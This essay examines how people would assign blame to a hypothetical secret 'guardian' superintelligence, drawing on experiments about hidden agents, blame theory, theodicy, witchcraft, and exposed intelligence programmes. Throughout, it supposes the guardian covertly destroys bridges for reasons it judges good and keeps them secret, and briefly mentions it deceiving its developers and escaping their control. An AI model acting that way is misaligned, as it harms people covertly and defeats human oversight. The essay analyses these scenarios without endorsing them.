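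People can infer an unseen agent without being told of one when nothing else seems able to explain an event. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) found in three experiments that infants of 10 and 12 months expected a human hand, rather than another object, to have set a lifeless object moving, and could infer a hidden agent. They did not infer one if they had already seen the object move by itself. If adults reason similarly, a familiar cause such as rust may satisfy many of them, even though a guardian could have used the rust. Ordinary people would then be less suspicious than the earlier calculations about faulty routers imply.

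### Low offers, lost bets and a mechanical claw

The most direct evidence comes from *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009). Some participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They had to judge whether their partner was a person or a computer, and they more often chose a person when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually generous.

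Participants may simply have expected human partners to be greedy, since a person who keeps whatever the other player doesn't get has a reason to make a low offer and a computer doesn't. Morewedge therefore repeated the experiment with human partners who had no financial stake, and participants still attributed low offers to a human more often than they did other offers.

In his other experiments, participants judged whether an impartial person had influenced the result of a gamble, knowing that wins and losses were equally probable. They were most likely to infer that the person had influenced it when they lost. Good reasoning would not produce this difference. If the person doesn't care who wins, her involvement doesn't change the probability of a win or a loss, so neither outcome is evidence that she was involved.

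This is the closest experimental parallel to a public that suspects a guardian of causing its misfortunes but not its good luck, though it is still a distant one. The participants lost bets rather than relatives, and a stranger in an experiment has no reputation. One explanation for the bias is that people tend to take credit for success and protect their opinion of themselves by blaming someone else for failure. That wouldn't apply to the victim of a bridge collapse, who has no failure of her own to excuse, but it might apply to the engineer who inspected the bridge.

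Hamlin and Baron looked for the bias in infants, who are probably too young to care about their reputation. They showed 40 six-month-olds a puppet show in which a toy horse struggled to open a box with a toy inside. Half of the infants saw a mechanical claw help the horse open the lid, and the other half saw the claw slam it shut.

The researchers then tested whether the infants treated the claw as something with goals. The claw repeatedly grasped one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The toys then changed places, and the claw reached either for the other toy or for the same toy in its new position. Infants who think the claw wants a particular toy should look longer when it reaches for the other one. Sixteen of the 20 infants who had seen the claw slam the box looked longer when it switched toys, compared with nine of the 20 who had seen it help.

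The infants might have been reacting to the noisy lid rather than to any harm to the horse. A second experiment, with 40 different infants, replaced the horse with another claw, so the lid opened or shut in the same way but nobody was helped or thwarted. The difference largely disappeared. Eleven of the 20 infants who saw the lid slam, and nine of the 20 who saw it open, looked longer at the change of toy.

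The evidence is weaker than those counts make it look. Hamlin and Baron began with 16 infants in each group and added four more after a preliminary analysis showed a partly significant result, which raises the chance of a false positive. They disclose this and describe it as common practice in infant research. The claim that harm to the horse made the difference also depends on a comparison between the two experiments that was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

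They argue that experience would not easily explain a bias toward seeing agents behind bad outcomes. Most of what agents do to a baby is kind, because adults feed, change and comfort it. If infants simply learned what agents usually do, they should associate agents with good outcomes. A guardian would therefore also find such a bias hard to remove by behaving well. But the study shows at most that seeing a claw slam a lid made infants attribute goals to it. The claw was in plain view, so the infants did not have to decide whether an unseen agent had caused a misfortune.

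### Bandits, tycoons and sheriffs

Morewedge's impartial participant had no reason to prefer one result to another, whereas a guardian has a purpose and people would know what it was supposed to be. Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, varied the agent's purpose. Participants repeatedly chose between two options and tried to learn which paid out more often. A hidden agent sometimes overrode the result. Depending on the round, the agent was adversarial and produced only losses, benevolent and produced only wins, or neutral and produced either at random. Participants knew which kind of agent they faced but never knew whether it had intervened on a particular turn.

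*Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, by Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, describes a later version of the task by the same group. Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and imagined that they were mining for gold in the Wild West. The better of two mines gave gold 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. In some territories a bandit sometimes replaced the gold with rocks, and in others a tycoon sometimes left extra gold. Each agent intervened on 9 of every 30 turns, and the researchers told participants this rate. After each turn, participants said whether they thought the agent had intervened.

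Suppose that someone digs at the better mine in the bandit's territory and finds rocks. The bandit intervenes 30% of the time and always leaves rocks. During the other 70% of turns, the mine produces rocks 30% of the time by itself. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the bandit was responsible is:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.51 ≈ 59%

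If she had found gold, the chance would be zero, because the bandit never leaves any. The same calculation gives very different answers for each kind of agent. The answer for the neutral agent rests on the assumption that gold and rocks are equally likely when the agent intervenes.

| Hidden agent at the better mine | Chance that it intervened, if the miner finds rocks | Chance that it intervened, if she finds gold |
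|---|---|---|
| Bandit, who leaves only rocks | 59% | 0% |
| Neutral agent, who leaves either at random | 42% | 23% |
| Tycoon, who leaves only gold | 0% | 38% |

The probability that the bandit was responsible also depends on the mine's record. Rocks from the worse mine are less surprising, so that probability is only 38%. The better something normally works, the more reason there is to suspect interference when it fails.

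The next step concerns what the miner learns. In an ordinary model of learning, people adjust their estimate of a mine by some fraction of their surprise, which is the difference between what they got and what they expected. The Bayesian model reduces the adjustment when an agent may have been responsible:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate) × chance that the agent did not intervene

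Suppose the miner expects gold 70% of the time, counts gold as 1 and rocks as 0, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If she finds rocks in the tycoon's territory, they must have come from the mine, and her estimate falls from 70% to 63%. In the bandit's territory, the chance that the rocks came from the mine is 41%, so her estimate falls to about 67%, less than half as large a drop.

*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, in which participants behaved broadly as the model predicted. They learned less from losses than from wins when the hidden agent was adversarial, and less from wins than from losses when it was benevolent. Some of the 255 took part in a preregistered replication.

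Beliefs about the agent's intentions therefore changed where the blame went. Losses in a bandit's territory were partly the bandit's fault, so the miner had little reason to change what she did. The same losses in a tycoon's territory were evidence against the mine. Cohen and Nussenbaum give an everyday example in *The hidden agent of decision making*. A student who blames her bad marks on her study habits may study more, but one who blames a harsh teacher may carry on as before. Engineers who blamed a guardian for their failed bridges could likewise neglect the bridges, which is one of the drawbacks to weigh when comparing the three arrangements.

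In the scanner study, the researchers compared a model that used the true 30% intervention rate with one that used the average of each participant's own answers about whether the agent had intervened. The second model probably described most participants better, with a probability of 0.82 against 0.17. But someone can accept a rate of 30% and still name the agent on many more turns than that. In the bandit's territory, for example, 51% of the digs at the better mine produce rocks, and the bandit is the more likely explanation each time. The result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore an intervention rate that a guardian truthfully published.

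### Why a fair-minded observer might blame more than she credits

In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* (2020), Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues gave a version of the task to 90 people aged 7 to 25. A robber replaced gold with rocks, a millionaire added gold, and a "sneaky sheriff" left gold or rocks at random. Participants knew that each character intervened on a small number of turns, but did not know the true rate, which was 30%.

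People of all ages blamed losses mostly on the robber, less often on the sheriff and rarely on the millionaire. This pattern reversed for wins, which they credited mostly to the millionaire. But across all three territories, they more often attributed rocks than gold to the agent. Cohen and colleagues connect this with an optimistic bias in adults, who tend to attribute bad outcomes to outside causes more than they do good ones.

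Some of the difference may come from good reasoning. The better mine in this version gave gold 80% of the time, and participants learned to choose it. In 100 digs there in the sheriff's territory, the sheriff should leave gold 15 times and rocks 15 times. The other 70 digs should give about 56 pieces of gold and 14 lots of rocks. The sheriff is then responsible for 15 of the 29 losses (52%), but only 15 of the 71 wins (21%). An unbiased miner who answers "yes" whenever the sheriff is the more likely explanation would blame him for all 29 losses and credit him with none of the wins. Real participants were less consistent, but an observer can see an agent's hand mainly in bad events without being biased against the agent.

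If events turn out badly more often when the agent intervenes than when it doesn't, a bad event is stronger evidence of the agent than a good one. The sheriff leaves rocks half of the time, while the better mine yields them only a fifth of the time, so rocks are the stronger sign of the sheriff.

Because modern bridges rarely collapse, a guardian that mostly helps could still cause a large share of the collapses. Suppose there are a million bridges, and one in 10,000 would collapse in a given year if left alone. The guardian intervenes on 10,000 of them, quietly strengthening 9,900 and bringing down 100 for reasons it considers good. About 99 of the other 990,000 collapse by themselves. The guardian has then caused about half of all the collapses, even though it helped 99 bridges for each one it destroyed, and it has touched only about 1% of the bridges still standing. Someone who knew these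 numbers would be right to think of the guardian when she heard about a collapse but not when she crossed a bridge safely.

People could notice a dramatic rescue, since it is as unusual as a collapse, but successful prevention often leaves nothing to notice. In Morewedge's gambles, people blamed an agent more for losses even when the odds gave them no reason to. A guardian might therefore have to contend with this bias as well as the difficulty of noticing what it prevents.

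The youngest participants in Cohen's study complicate the link between blame and learning. They attributed more outcomes to the hidden agents than older people did, but the model that best described the choices of most children under 13 left out the agents. A child could say that the robber had taken the gold and still think worse of the mine for producing rocks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the children may have felt less certain of their attributions. This is limited comfort, because adults did take the agents into account, but it shows that asking people whom they blame may not reveal what they will do next.

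### Would people take a guardian for a tycoon?

The finding that people rarely blamed the millionaire depends heavily on how the experiment worked, so it may not apply to a guardian that exists to protect people. The instructions said that the millionaire only ever left gold, and an experimenter corrected any participant who blamed the millionaire for rocks during practice. Outside the laboratory, nobody could guarantee that a guardian never does harm. A guardian willing to sacrifice one bridge to save many lives would sometimes cause harm deliberately, so an informed public would have to treat it as part millionaire and part bandit, without knowing the proportions.

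In experiments with adults and preschool children, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) found support for what they call a good intention prior. When an action has both a good and a bad effect, people presume that the actor meant to produce the good one, although further evidence can change their minds. Someone who learned that the guardian had destroyed the bridge to stop a deadly cargo would therefore probably assume that it meant to save lives and that the forty deaths were a side effect.

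Secrecy would deprive the guardian of much of this advantage, because the presumption favours an actor whose action has a good effect that people can see. After the bridge collapses, the public sees forty deaths and a corroded cable. The people who would have died from the cargo are alive, but they don't know they were in danger, so the public doesn't learn of the good effect.

Good intentions can also bring extra blame. Sarin and Cushman's *The Price of Good Intentions* builds on earlier findings that people hold a well-meaning agent more responsible for a bad outcome than they hold an ill-meaning agent for a good one. In its studies, participants who were not explicitly told what the agent had done inferred that the well-meaning agent must have acted worse than the ill-meaning one. They judged both agents incompetent.

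With an acknowledged guardian, the public would be in a similar position, knowing its intentions and the outcome but not what it did. But incompetence is an unlikely explanation when the agent is a superintelligence. People who ruled it out would have to conclude that the guardian wanted the bridge to fall, chose to let it fall, or had nothing to do with it. None of these experiments included an agent that was both kind and almost incapable of error, so they don't show which conclusion people would choose.

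## Why are some unseen powers forgiven and others accused?

Many people who believe an unseen power could have prevented a disaster still do not blame it. Few American believers blame God for suffering, but people in many societies accuse witches of causing illness and accidents. The difference depends partly on what character people presume the power to have, whether they can blame someone else, and whether they can stop believing in the power when they lose patience with it. A guardian would have much of the power that believers see in God, but not all of God's protection from blame.

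### Blame for letting something happen

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of a series of questions. Someone notices that an event has broken a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, she may be sad or angry, but she has nobody to blame. If an agent did, she asks whether it acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, she considers the agent's reasons, and a good enough reason removes most of the blame. If it was unintentional, she blames the agent only if she thinks it had a duty to prevent the event and could have done so.

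Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of these questions by describing bad events to participants and letting them ask for more information. They asked mainly about causes, then about intention, and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. In another version, the researchers offered pieces of information one at a time, and the same order appeared even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece. There is less direct evidence about duty because most experiments use stories in which the duty is obvious.

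When a bridge collapses today, these questions usually lead to the corroded cable and perhaps to an inspector who missed it. If people knew a guardian existed, the questions would also lead to the guardian. Malle and colleagues treat letting someone die as behaviour that involves an agent. A mourner who thinks the guardian *let* the collapse *happen* has therefore already decided that an agent was involved, and next asks whether it acted intentionally. If the guardian foresaw the collapse and held back, it did so on purpose, and she will want to know its reasons, which are secret.

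If the guardian did not foresee the collapse, she will ask whether it had the duty and the capacity to prevent it. A system that exists to protect people plainly has the duty. Malle and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Hamilton in which people held those higher in a hierarchy to stricter duties of prevention. They also cite an experiment in which participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to putting on seat belts. It is always easy to imagine something a superintelligence could have done to prevent the harm, such as making a phone call to close the bridge.

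If the guardian caused one collapse in a thousand and could have stopped the rest, "the guardian allowed this" would be true of the other 999. That would not make it blameworthy for all of them, since preventing every accident might require supervising everyone's life. In experiments, people generally judge letting harm happen less harshly than causing it. But because the accusation would nearly always be true, it would be hard for the guardian to answer without explaining why it did not act.

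Malle and colleagues point out that people expect an accuser to explain why someone deserves blame, and that others can check the explanation. This ordinarily puts some restraint on accusers. A guardian's accusers could cite its duty and capacity, which nobody disputes, and nobody could check whether it had a good excuse.

People who blame the guardian for allowing a collapse might also come to believe that it caused the collapse. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues by the legal scholar Barbara Spellman, argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly, with thoughts about what might have happened instead playing a part. If so, a mourner who has spent months thinking about how easily the guardian could have saved a bridge may find it easier to believe that the guardian brought it down.

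### Why prevention earns little credit

Blame for what the guardian allowed would matter less if people also gave it credit for what it prevented. American voters do not seem to reward politicians for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with county votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for each county's usual politics and for national swings.

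Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, meaning money spent after a disaster. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training, brought no detectable reward, yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage on average. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

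Voters may ignore flood protection because nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without it. This explanation fits a guardian best, but Healy and Malhotra could not test it directly. They found evidence against some other explanations. Voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so uncertainty about which president to thank is probably not the main reason. Voters also ignored large projects as well as small ones.

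Voters also rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it paid to clear a town's debris. People may therefore reward what they personally receive, whether or not they can imagine the alternative. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward prevention that helped them personally.

The evidence on blame is more reassuring. Disaster damage had no statistically significant effect on the vote in this study, although earlier work by Achen and Bartels found that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods. The study's result may not apply to a guardian superintelligence, because people don't think a president could have stopped a hurricane but might think a superintelligence could.

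Effective protection could even make people less forgiving. If a guardian prevented every plane crash for thirty years, passengers would come to see safe flights as normal. A crash in the thirty-first year would then look like the guardian's choice, because it had already shown it could stop crashes.

### Believers who do not blame God

The obvious counterexample is God, whom many people believe to be all-powerful and aware of every disaster. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Blame God or Say Faith Has Been Shaken* (2021), based on a survey taken during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that most American adults thought the idea that bad things sometimes just happen explained suffering well. Many also blamed people's own actions and the structure of society.

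Faithwire's *Do Americans Blame God for Chaos, Pain, Death and Suffering?* (2021) reports Pew's findings on people who believed in God or a higher power. Of these believers, 80% attributed most of the world's suffering to people rather than to God, and 56% said that God does not step in because the suffering is part of a larger plan. Only 17% said they were often or sometimes angry with God for allowing it.

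Anger appears more common in research that asks about people's own experience. *Anger toward God* (2011), by the psychologist Julie Exline and colleagues, reports five studies that included students, bereaved people and cancer survivors, as well as data from a 1988 national survey. In that survey, 63% of Americans said they sometimes felt angry with God, according to The Christian Post's *Study: Anger Toward God Linked to Poor Mental Health*, though Live Science's *At God We Rage* describes the question as whether people had *ever* been angry with God. Pew asked about anger over the existence of suffering, so the two figures do not show that Americans have become more forgiving.

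People close to a particular loss are often angry. Exline and the nurse Maryjo Prince-Paul surveyed 147 relatives of hospice patients. More than four in ten reported at least some anger with God, mainly because they had watched someone they loved suffer, according to Case Western Reserve University. In *If I Tell others about my Anger toward God*, Exline and Grubbs (2011) asked 471 people to describe an incident involving suffering, and 256 reported negative feelings toward God. A national poll about a guardian might likewise find little anger even if the families of people killed on the bridge were furious.

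Blame differs from anger because it also requires a judgement that someone did wrong. Exline told Live Science that people can be angry at God while still loving or respecting him. According to ChurchLeaders, she and her colleagues found that more religious people were more likely to see God as well-meaning and less likely to stay angry.

This could mean that trust in God's character protects him from blame, or that people who blamed him have left religion. In Exline's research, students who did not believe in God reported more anger at him over their lifetimes than believers did. Among the hospice relatives, the less religious also reported more anger. Surveys of current believers miss anyone who stopped believing because they decided that a good God would not allow such suffering.

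People could not deal with their anger at a guardian in that way, because everyone would know it existed. Someone who could no longer see how a guardian with both good intentions and enough power could have allowed the collapse would have to conclude that it lacked one or the other. Pew's figures therefore probably understate the blame a guardian would face, though nobody can say by how much.

*Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010), by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, partly conflicts with the idea that people excuse God. Gray and Wegner argue that people understand morality in terms of two roles, an agent who acts and a patient who is helped or harmed. When someone suffers and no human agent is responsible, people tend to see God as the agent. Gray and Wegner call him the "God of the Moral Gaps", a name quoted in Patheos' *Someone to blame when disaster strikes* (2009).

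The theory and Pew's results are compatible if people can attribute an event to God without blaming him, as when a believer says that a child's death was part of God's plan. People might also attribute a disaster to a guardian without blaming it. But the theory suggests that they would be most likely to think of the guardian when they see no other agent. If a drunk driver had rammed the bridge, people would see him as the agent, but if a cable had corroded, they could give that role to the guardian, since everyone would know it exists.

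### How justifications absorb blame

Believers have inherited centuries of theodicies, or justifications of why a good God permits evil. Different theodicies interrupt blame at different points in the questions that Malle and colleagues describe. People could adapt only some of them to a guardian.

| Justification | How it reduces blame | Could it excuse a guardian? |
|---|---|---|
| People cause suffering, and God leaves them free | It shifts blame to the people who acted | Often for crimes, but hardly for a corroded cable |
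| Suffering serves a larger plan | It supplies a good reason | Yes, for people who trust the guardian's plan |
| God's power has limits | It denies that he could have prevented the harm | Sometimes, though a guardian that revealed its limits would help its enemies |
| God makes up for suffering after death | It makes the harm less final | No |
| Humans are in no position to judge God | It rejects the demand for reasons | Less easily, since people would know the guardian began as a machine |

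A larger plan is the most flexible of these, because it can justify almost any event. Suppose a woman thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that the guardian is benevolent rather than indifferent. She also thinks that a serious, preventable disaster is twice as likely under an indifferent guardian. Each disaster then halves her odds:

odds after n disasters = 99 ÷ 2ⁿ

After seven disasters, the odds that the guardian is benevolent are about 0.8 to 1, so she should think it is more likely to be indifferent. Her neighbour starts with the same odds she did, but he believes that a benevolent guardian would allow just as many disasters as an indifferent one, for reasons he can't understand. No number of disasters would therefore give him a reason to change his mind.

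The woman is being unfair if she counts only disasters. Periods without one are evidence that the guardian is benevolent, so they should raise her estimate of the odds that it is. If people overlook successful prevention, they will tend not to make this adjustment. The neighbour's trust is more stable, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the guardian deserves it, because he would keep trusting an indifferent guardian too.

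Keeley first compared supernatural explanations with conspiracy theories in *God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory*. His later paper, *Is a belief in providence the same as a belief in conspiracy?* (2018), extends the comparison to Providence, the belief that God has a plan for the world and may intervene to carry it out. A God who works unseen towards his own ends resembles the bankers or Freemasons whom conspiracy theorists imagine secretly controlling events.

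Religious belief and belief in a conspiracy can have much the same structure and still produce opposite feelings. A religious believer who can't explain a tragedy may take comfort in thinking that somebody intended it, while a conspiracy theorist may find the same thought alarming. The clearest difference between them is whether they think the hidden planner is good.

The philosopher Glenn Bezalel has suggested that religious worldviews and conspiracy theories are both frames that determine what a person will accept as an explanation, and so are neither rational nor irrational. *Conspiracy theories and religious worldviews* rejects this view because it fits badly with people's reasonable doubts about the most preposterous examples of each. The same objection applies to a guardian's admirers and accusers. They may be unable to persuade each other, but either side could still be reasoning badly.

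### Witches and collapsing granaries

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of what is now South Sudan in the 1920s. His *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) describes how raised granaries occasionally collapsed and injured people sitting under them to escape the heat. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports. They used witchcraft to explain why a granary fell when those particular people were underneath.

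People might think about the bridge in much the same way. The Azande accepted the physical explanation, so proof that termites had caused the collapse wouldn't have changed their minds about witchcraft. People who know a guardian exists could likewise accept the engineers' report and still ask why the cable snapped when it did. They would have better reason to ask than the Azande did, because the guardian would exist and might have chosen the moment.

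Even the Azande did not blame witchcraft for everything. A man who lied or committed adultery could not use it as an excuse, and neighbours might decide that a potter whose pots cracked was simply bad at his work. Someone who fell ill suspected people who envied or disliked him and put their names to an oracle, a ritual in which the diviner poisoned a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer. If the oracle identified a neighbour, he could blow water on the dead chicken's wing and say he wished the sick man well.

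The oracle was worthless as evidence, but it gave people a way to settle a quarrel. They would have no such way to settle an accusation against a guardian. The guardian might express sympathy after every disaster, but people would not know whether it was apologising. If it expressed regret after only some disasters, they would start looking for a pattern.

Belief in witchcraft is still widespread, but it varies greatly between countries. In *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (2022), the economist Boris Gershman assembled survey data from many countries. According to ScienceAlert's *Massive global study shows belief in witchcraft is more abundant than you might think*, about 40% of the people surveyed believed in some form of witchcraft, but the share was 9% in Sweden and 90% in Tunisia. The shares would not differ so much if people everywhere were equally inclined to attribute misfortune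 to malicious unseen agents.

Gershman found that witchcraft beliefs were more common in countries with weak institutions and less common among educated and economically secure people. In a 2016 study, he had also found lower trust in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where more people held these beliefs. These correlations do not show whether witchcraft beliefs reduce trust or whether people who already distrust their neighbours are quicker to believe in witches. It is also unclear whether a guardian would resemble a strong institution or a weak one. It might keep order better than any government, but citizens could not appeal to it as they can to a court.

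Some people believe in both God and witches, and The Jerusalem Post reports Gershman's finding that witchcraft beliefs do not conflict with religious belief. Someone can therefore forgive God for allowing an illness and accuse a neighbour of causing it. This suggests that blame depends partly on the character people think a power has, although having a malicious neighbour to blame may also make it easier to excuse God. A guardian with no supernatural rivals could share the blame only with human beings or chance.

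### Does presumed character decide?

God and witches differ in power and in what people can do about them, as well as in character, so comparing them cannot show the effect of character alone. An experiment can vary what people know about an actor's morality while keeping everything else the same. In *Belief in conspiracy theories*, Van Prooijen and Jostmann (2013) told participants how moral oil companies were, then asked whether the companies had helped plan the war in Iraq. The information affected people's answers only when the researchers had drawn their attention to feelings of uncertainty. A second study, which used an invented newspaper article about a political leader who died in a car accident, had similar results.

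The car accident is especially relevant because it could be ordinary bad luck or the work of somebody powerful. When participants felt uncertain, they seem to have judged how plausible a plot was by how moral the powerful were. An acknowledged guardian's secrecy would leave people uncertain about every such accident. Its moral reputation might therefore strongly affect what they believed, and a good reputation could protect it as much as a bad one could harm it. However, the studies concerned companies and governments, and lasted a single session.

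Other research suggests that a good reputation offers only limited protection. *Expecting the worst* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a study in which researchers asked more than 400 people how likely someone with a particular moral trait was to act against it. Participants thought an honest person was more likely to do something dishonest than a dishonest person was to do something honest. A guardian with a perfect record might therefore lose its reputation for goodness more easily than a distrusted guardian could gain one.

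People may also expect the worst when someone has mixed motives. Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020), in *The worst-motive fallacy*, asked 323 people to predict what characters in short stories would do. Participants expected the characters to act on their worst motive, and to behave worse than the participants themselves would have preferred. If the same holds for the bridge, people who could imagine both a noble and a sinister reason for the collapse would assume the sinister one.

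A larger, preregistered experiment with 967 people gave only partial support. Participants again expected others to be more willing than themselves to do things they considered morally bad. They also again expected the characters to act on their worst motive in the original stories, but not in a new set, so this expectation may depend on details of the story. It also concerns ordinary people with mixed motives, and a guardian's motives may not be mixed.

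Participants in the gold-mining experiments knew each hidden agent's character in advance. People would have to judge a guardian's character from events, then use that judgment to explain the same events.

### What would a guardian resemble?

Like God, a guardian would be powerful and meant to protect people, and its reasons would be obscure. But like a witch, it would act on particular people at particular times, and it might sometimes harm them deliberately. It would also resemble a government, because people would see protection as its job rather than a favour. Secret services may be a closer comparison than either God or witches, because they combine protection with deliberate, hidden harm.

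If a company built the guardian, bereaved families could also accuse the engineers who designed its goals or the officials who allowed its release. This might spare the guardian some anger, much as human wrongdoing helps to excuse God. But people who already disliked the company might blame the guardian more if they thought it shared the company's faults.

Whether people blamed the guardian would depend a lot on how it came to power. If they had tested it for years before choosing to trust it, they would have some independent evidence of its character. If it had deceived its developers and escaped their control, it would have shown that it was willing to deceive people for its own purposes, even if those purposes were good. Governments might also describe the same guardian differently, so that its silence after a disaster looked like restraint to people in one country and guilt to people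 in another.

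## What happened to public belief when secret programmes came to light?

People know that secret services exist but not what they do from day to day, as would be the case with an acknowledged guardian. When outsiders have exposed one of these services' operations, people have tended to become suspicious of the institutions connected with it, including some that had done nothing wrong. But surveys do not show that Americans have become more likely to believe conspiracy theories in general.

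### The disclosures of the 1970s

In 1975 the United States Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the country's intelligence agencies. The Church Committee confirmed that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, and had spent years opening Americans' letters. It also showed that between 1956 and 1971, besides forging letters to activists, the FBI's COINTELPRO programme had used informers and planted rumours against communists, civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

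In 1953 the CIA began MKUltra, a programme to find ways to control people's minds. The idea of brainwashing behind it came out of the Korean War, according to Reason's *How a Government Mind Control Experiment Backfired* (2025). The CIA paid for experiments with LSD and other drugs, some of them on people who did not know they were taking part. In 1973 the agency's director ordered most of the records destroyed. Investigators could still prove that the experiments had happened, but they could not list everyone who had been harmed. Someone who had a breakdown in those years might reasonably wonder whether the experiments had caused it and never find out.

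As Church uncovered real conspiracies, many Americans came to believe that the government was conspiring against them personally. The historian Kathryn Olmsted, who wrote a book about the investigations, told News & Review's *Professor Kathryn Olmsted on political science and paranoia* that Church received thousands of letters. Some people may have been right, since the FBI had targeted private citizens, but others probably were not. Los Angeles Times' *Conspiracies run amok* (2021) describes callers to Olmsted who mixed plausible claims with impossible ones, such as a transmitter hidden in a molar.

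The letters show that a true disclosure can prompt false accusations, but not how often. People who felt persecuted were the most likely to write, and some of them would have blamed the government anyway.

### Olmsted's argument

Olmsted's *Real Enemies* (2009) is a history of American conspiracy theories from the First World War to the attacks of 11 September 2001. She said in UC Davis' *Why Are Conspiracy Theories So Persistent?* that in the nineteenth century the supposed conspirators were mostly Catholics, Mormons, Freemasons and other minorities. This began to change when the federal government grew during the First World War. Kirkus Reviews' review of *Real Enemies* quotes her claim that "institutionalized secrecy" inspired a new type of theory, in which the government itself was the conspirator.

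Kathryn Olmsted's account of the Kennedy assassination, as summarised in Jacksonian America's *Brief Review of Kathryn Olmsted, Real Enemies* (2012), shows how one secret can lead people to a false theory about something else. The government had approved plots to kill Castro, and after Kennedy's death in 1963 it withheld information that would have exposed them. Ordinary citizens noticed gaps in the official account and looked for evidence of what was missing. When officials and journalists criticised them, these citizens took the criticism as part of the cover-up.

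That last suspicion had some basis. In 1967 the CIA sent its stations a memo on how to answer critics of the official report, an episode that E-International Relations also covers. So the citizens were right that the government was hiding something and that some officials were working to discredit them, but this didn't show that the government had killed Kennedy.

A guardian could create the same kind of gap around an event it had no part in. If it withheld a sensor record from the bridge to protect an unrelated operation nearby, investigators would find the record missing and might draw the wrong conclusion.

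Proven conspiracies also serve as precedents for other theories. Jacksonian America lists later theories that the book covers, including ones about an alien crash at Roswell, the spread of crack cocaine in African American communities, and 11 September. People who believe that the CIA spread crack can cite COINTELPRO's attacks on Black organisations, and believers in mind control by television can cite MKUltra. In Scientific American's *State Secrecy Explains the Origins of the 'Deep State' Conspiracy Theory* (2024), Olmsted traces belief in a hidden government to the same history of excessive secrecy.

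MKUltra showed that the CIA was willing to drug people without their consent, but the experiments never produced a reliable method of mind control. Someone who cites MKUltra in support of a theory about television signals still has to explain how the signals would work. People who accuse a guardian wouldn't have to explain how it caused the harm, because everybody would already accept that it could do almost anything. The main remaining reason to doubt them would be the belief that the guardian wouldn't do such a thing, and one proven case of deliberate harm would remove that reason.

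It is harder to establish how much the disclosures changed American opinion. According to UC Davis, nearly 80% of Americans in 1964 trusted officials to do the right thing most or all of the time, but only about 36% did by the end of 1974. The Church Committee had not yet begun its work, so Vietnam and Watergate are better explanations for most of the fall. The belief that the government routinely conspires grew in the late 1960s and 1970s, especially after the committee's investigation, according to E-International Relations. That timing fits Olmsted's argument, but people who already distrusted the government may also have been more willing to believe the worst of what the committee found.

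### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

A disclosure in Pakistan gives much firmer evidence of cause and effect. In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the city of Abbottabad. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA.

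American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July a British newspaper revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccination since the early 2000s, according to the Cato Institute. After the newspaper's report, they intensified their campaign, accusing health workers of spying for the CIA and claiming that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured what happened next using a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. To avoid relying on parents' memories, they counted a vaccine only if the interviewer saw it recorded on the child's vaccination card.

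A simple comparison of children born before and after the disclosure could mislead, because other things also changed in 2011. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore also compared districts. Parents in places with more support for Islamist parties were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and to believe them, so any effect should have been larger there. The method is called difference in differences:

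effect = change in high-support districts − change in low-support districts

Suppose vaccination rose from 50% to 52% in low-support districts and fell from 50% to 44% in high-support ones. The estimated effect would be −6 − 2, or −8 percentage points. The actual analysis compared districts across the whole range of support, measured by each district's vote for an Islamist coalition in the 2008 election. It also allowed for lasting differences between districts and nationwide changes over time.

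The children's ages mattered because most children who are vaccinated against polio get their first dose within three months of birth. Most parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore decided whether to vaccinate before the ruse became known. Parents of children born after July 2011 made the decision knowing about the ruse, or at least after the rumours had spread. The main comparison left out children born in between.

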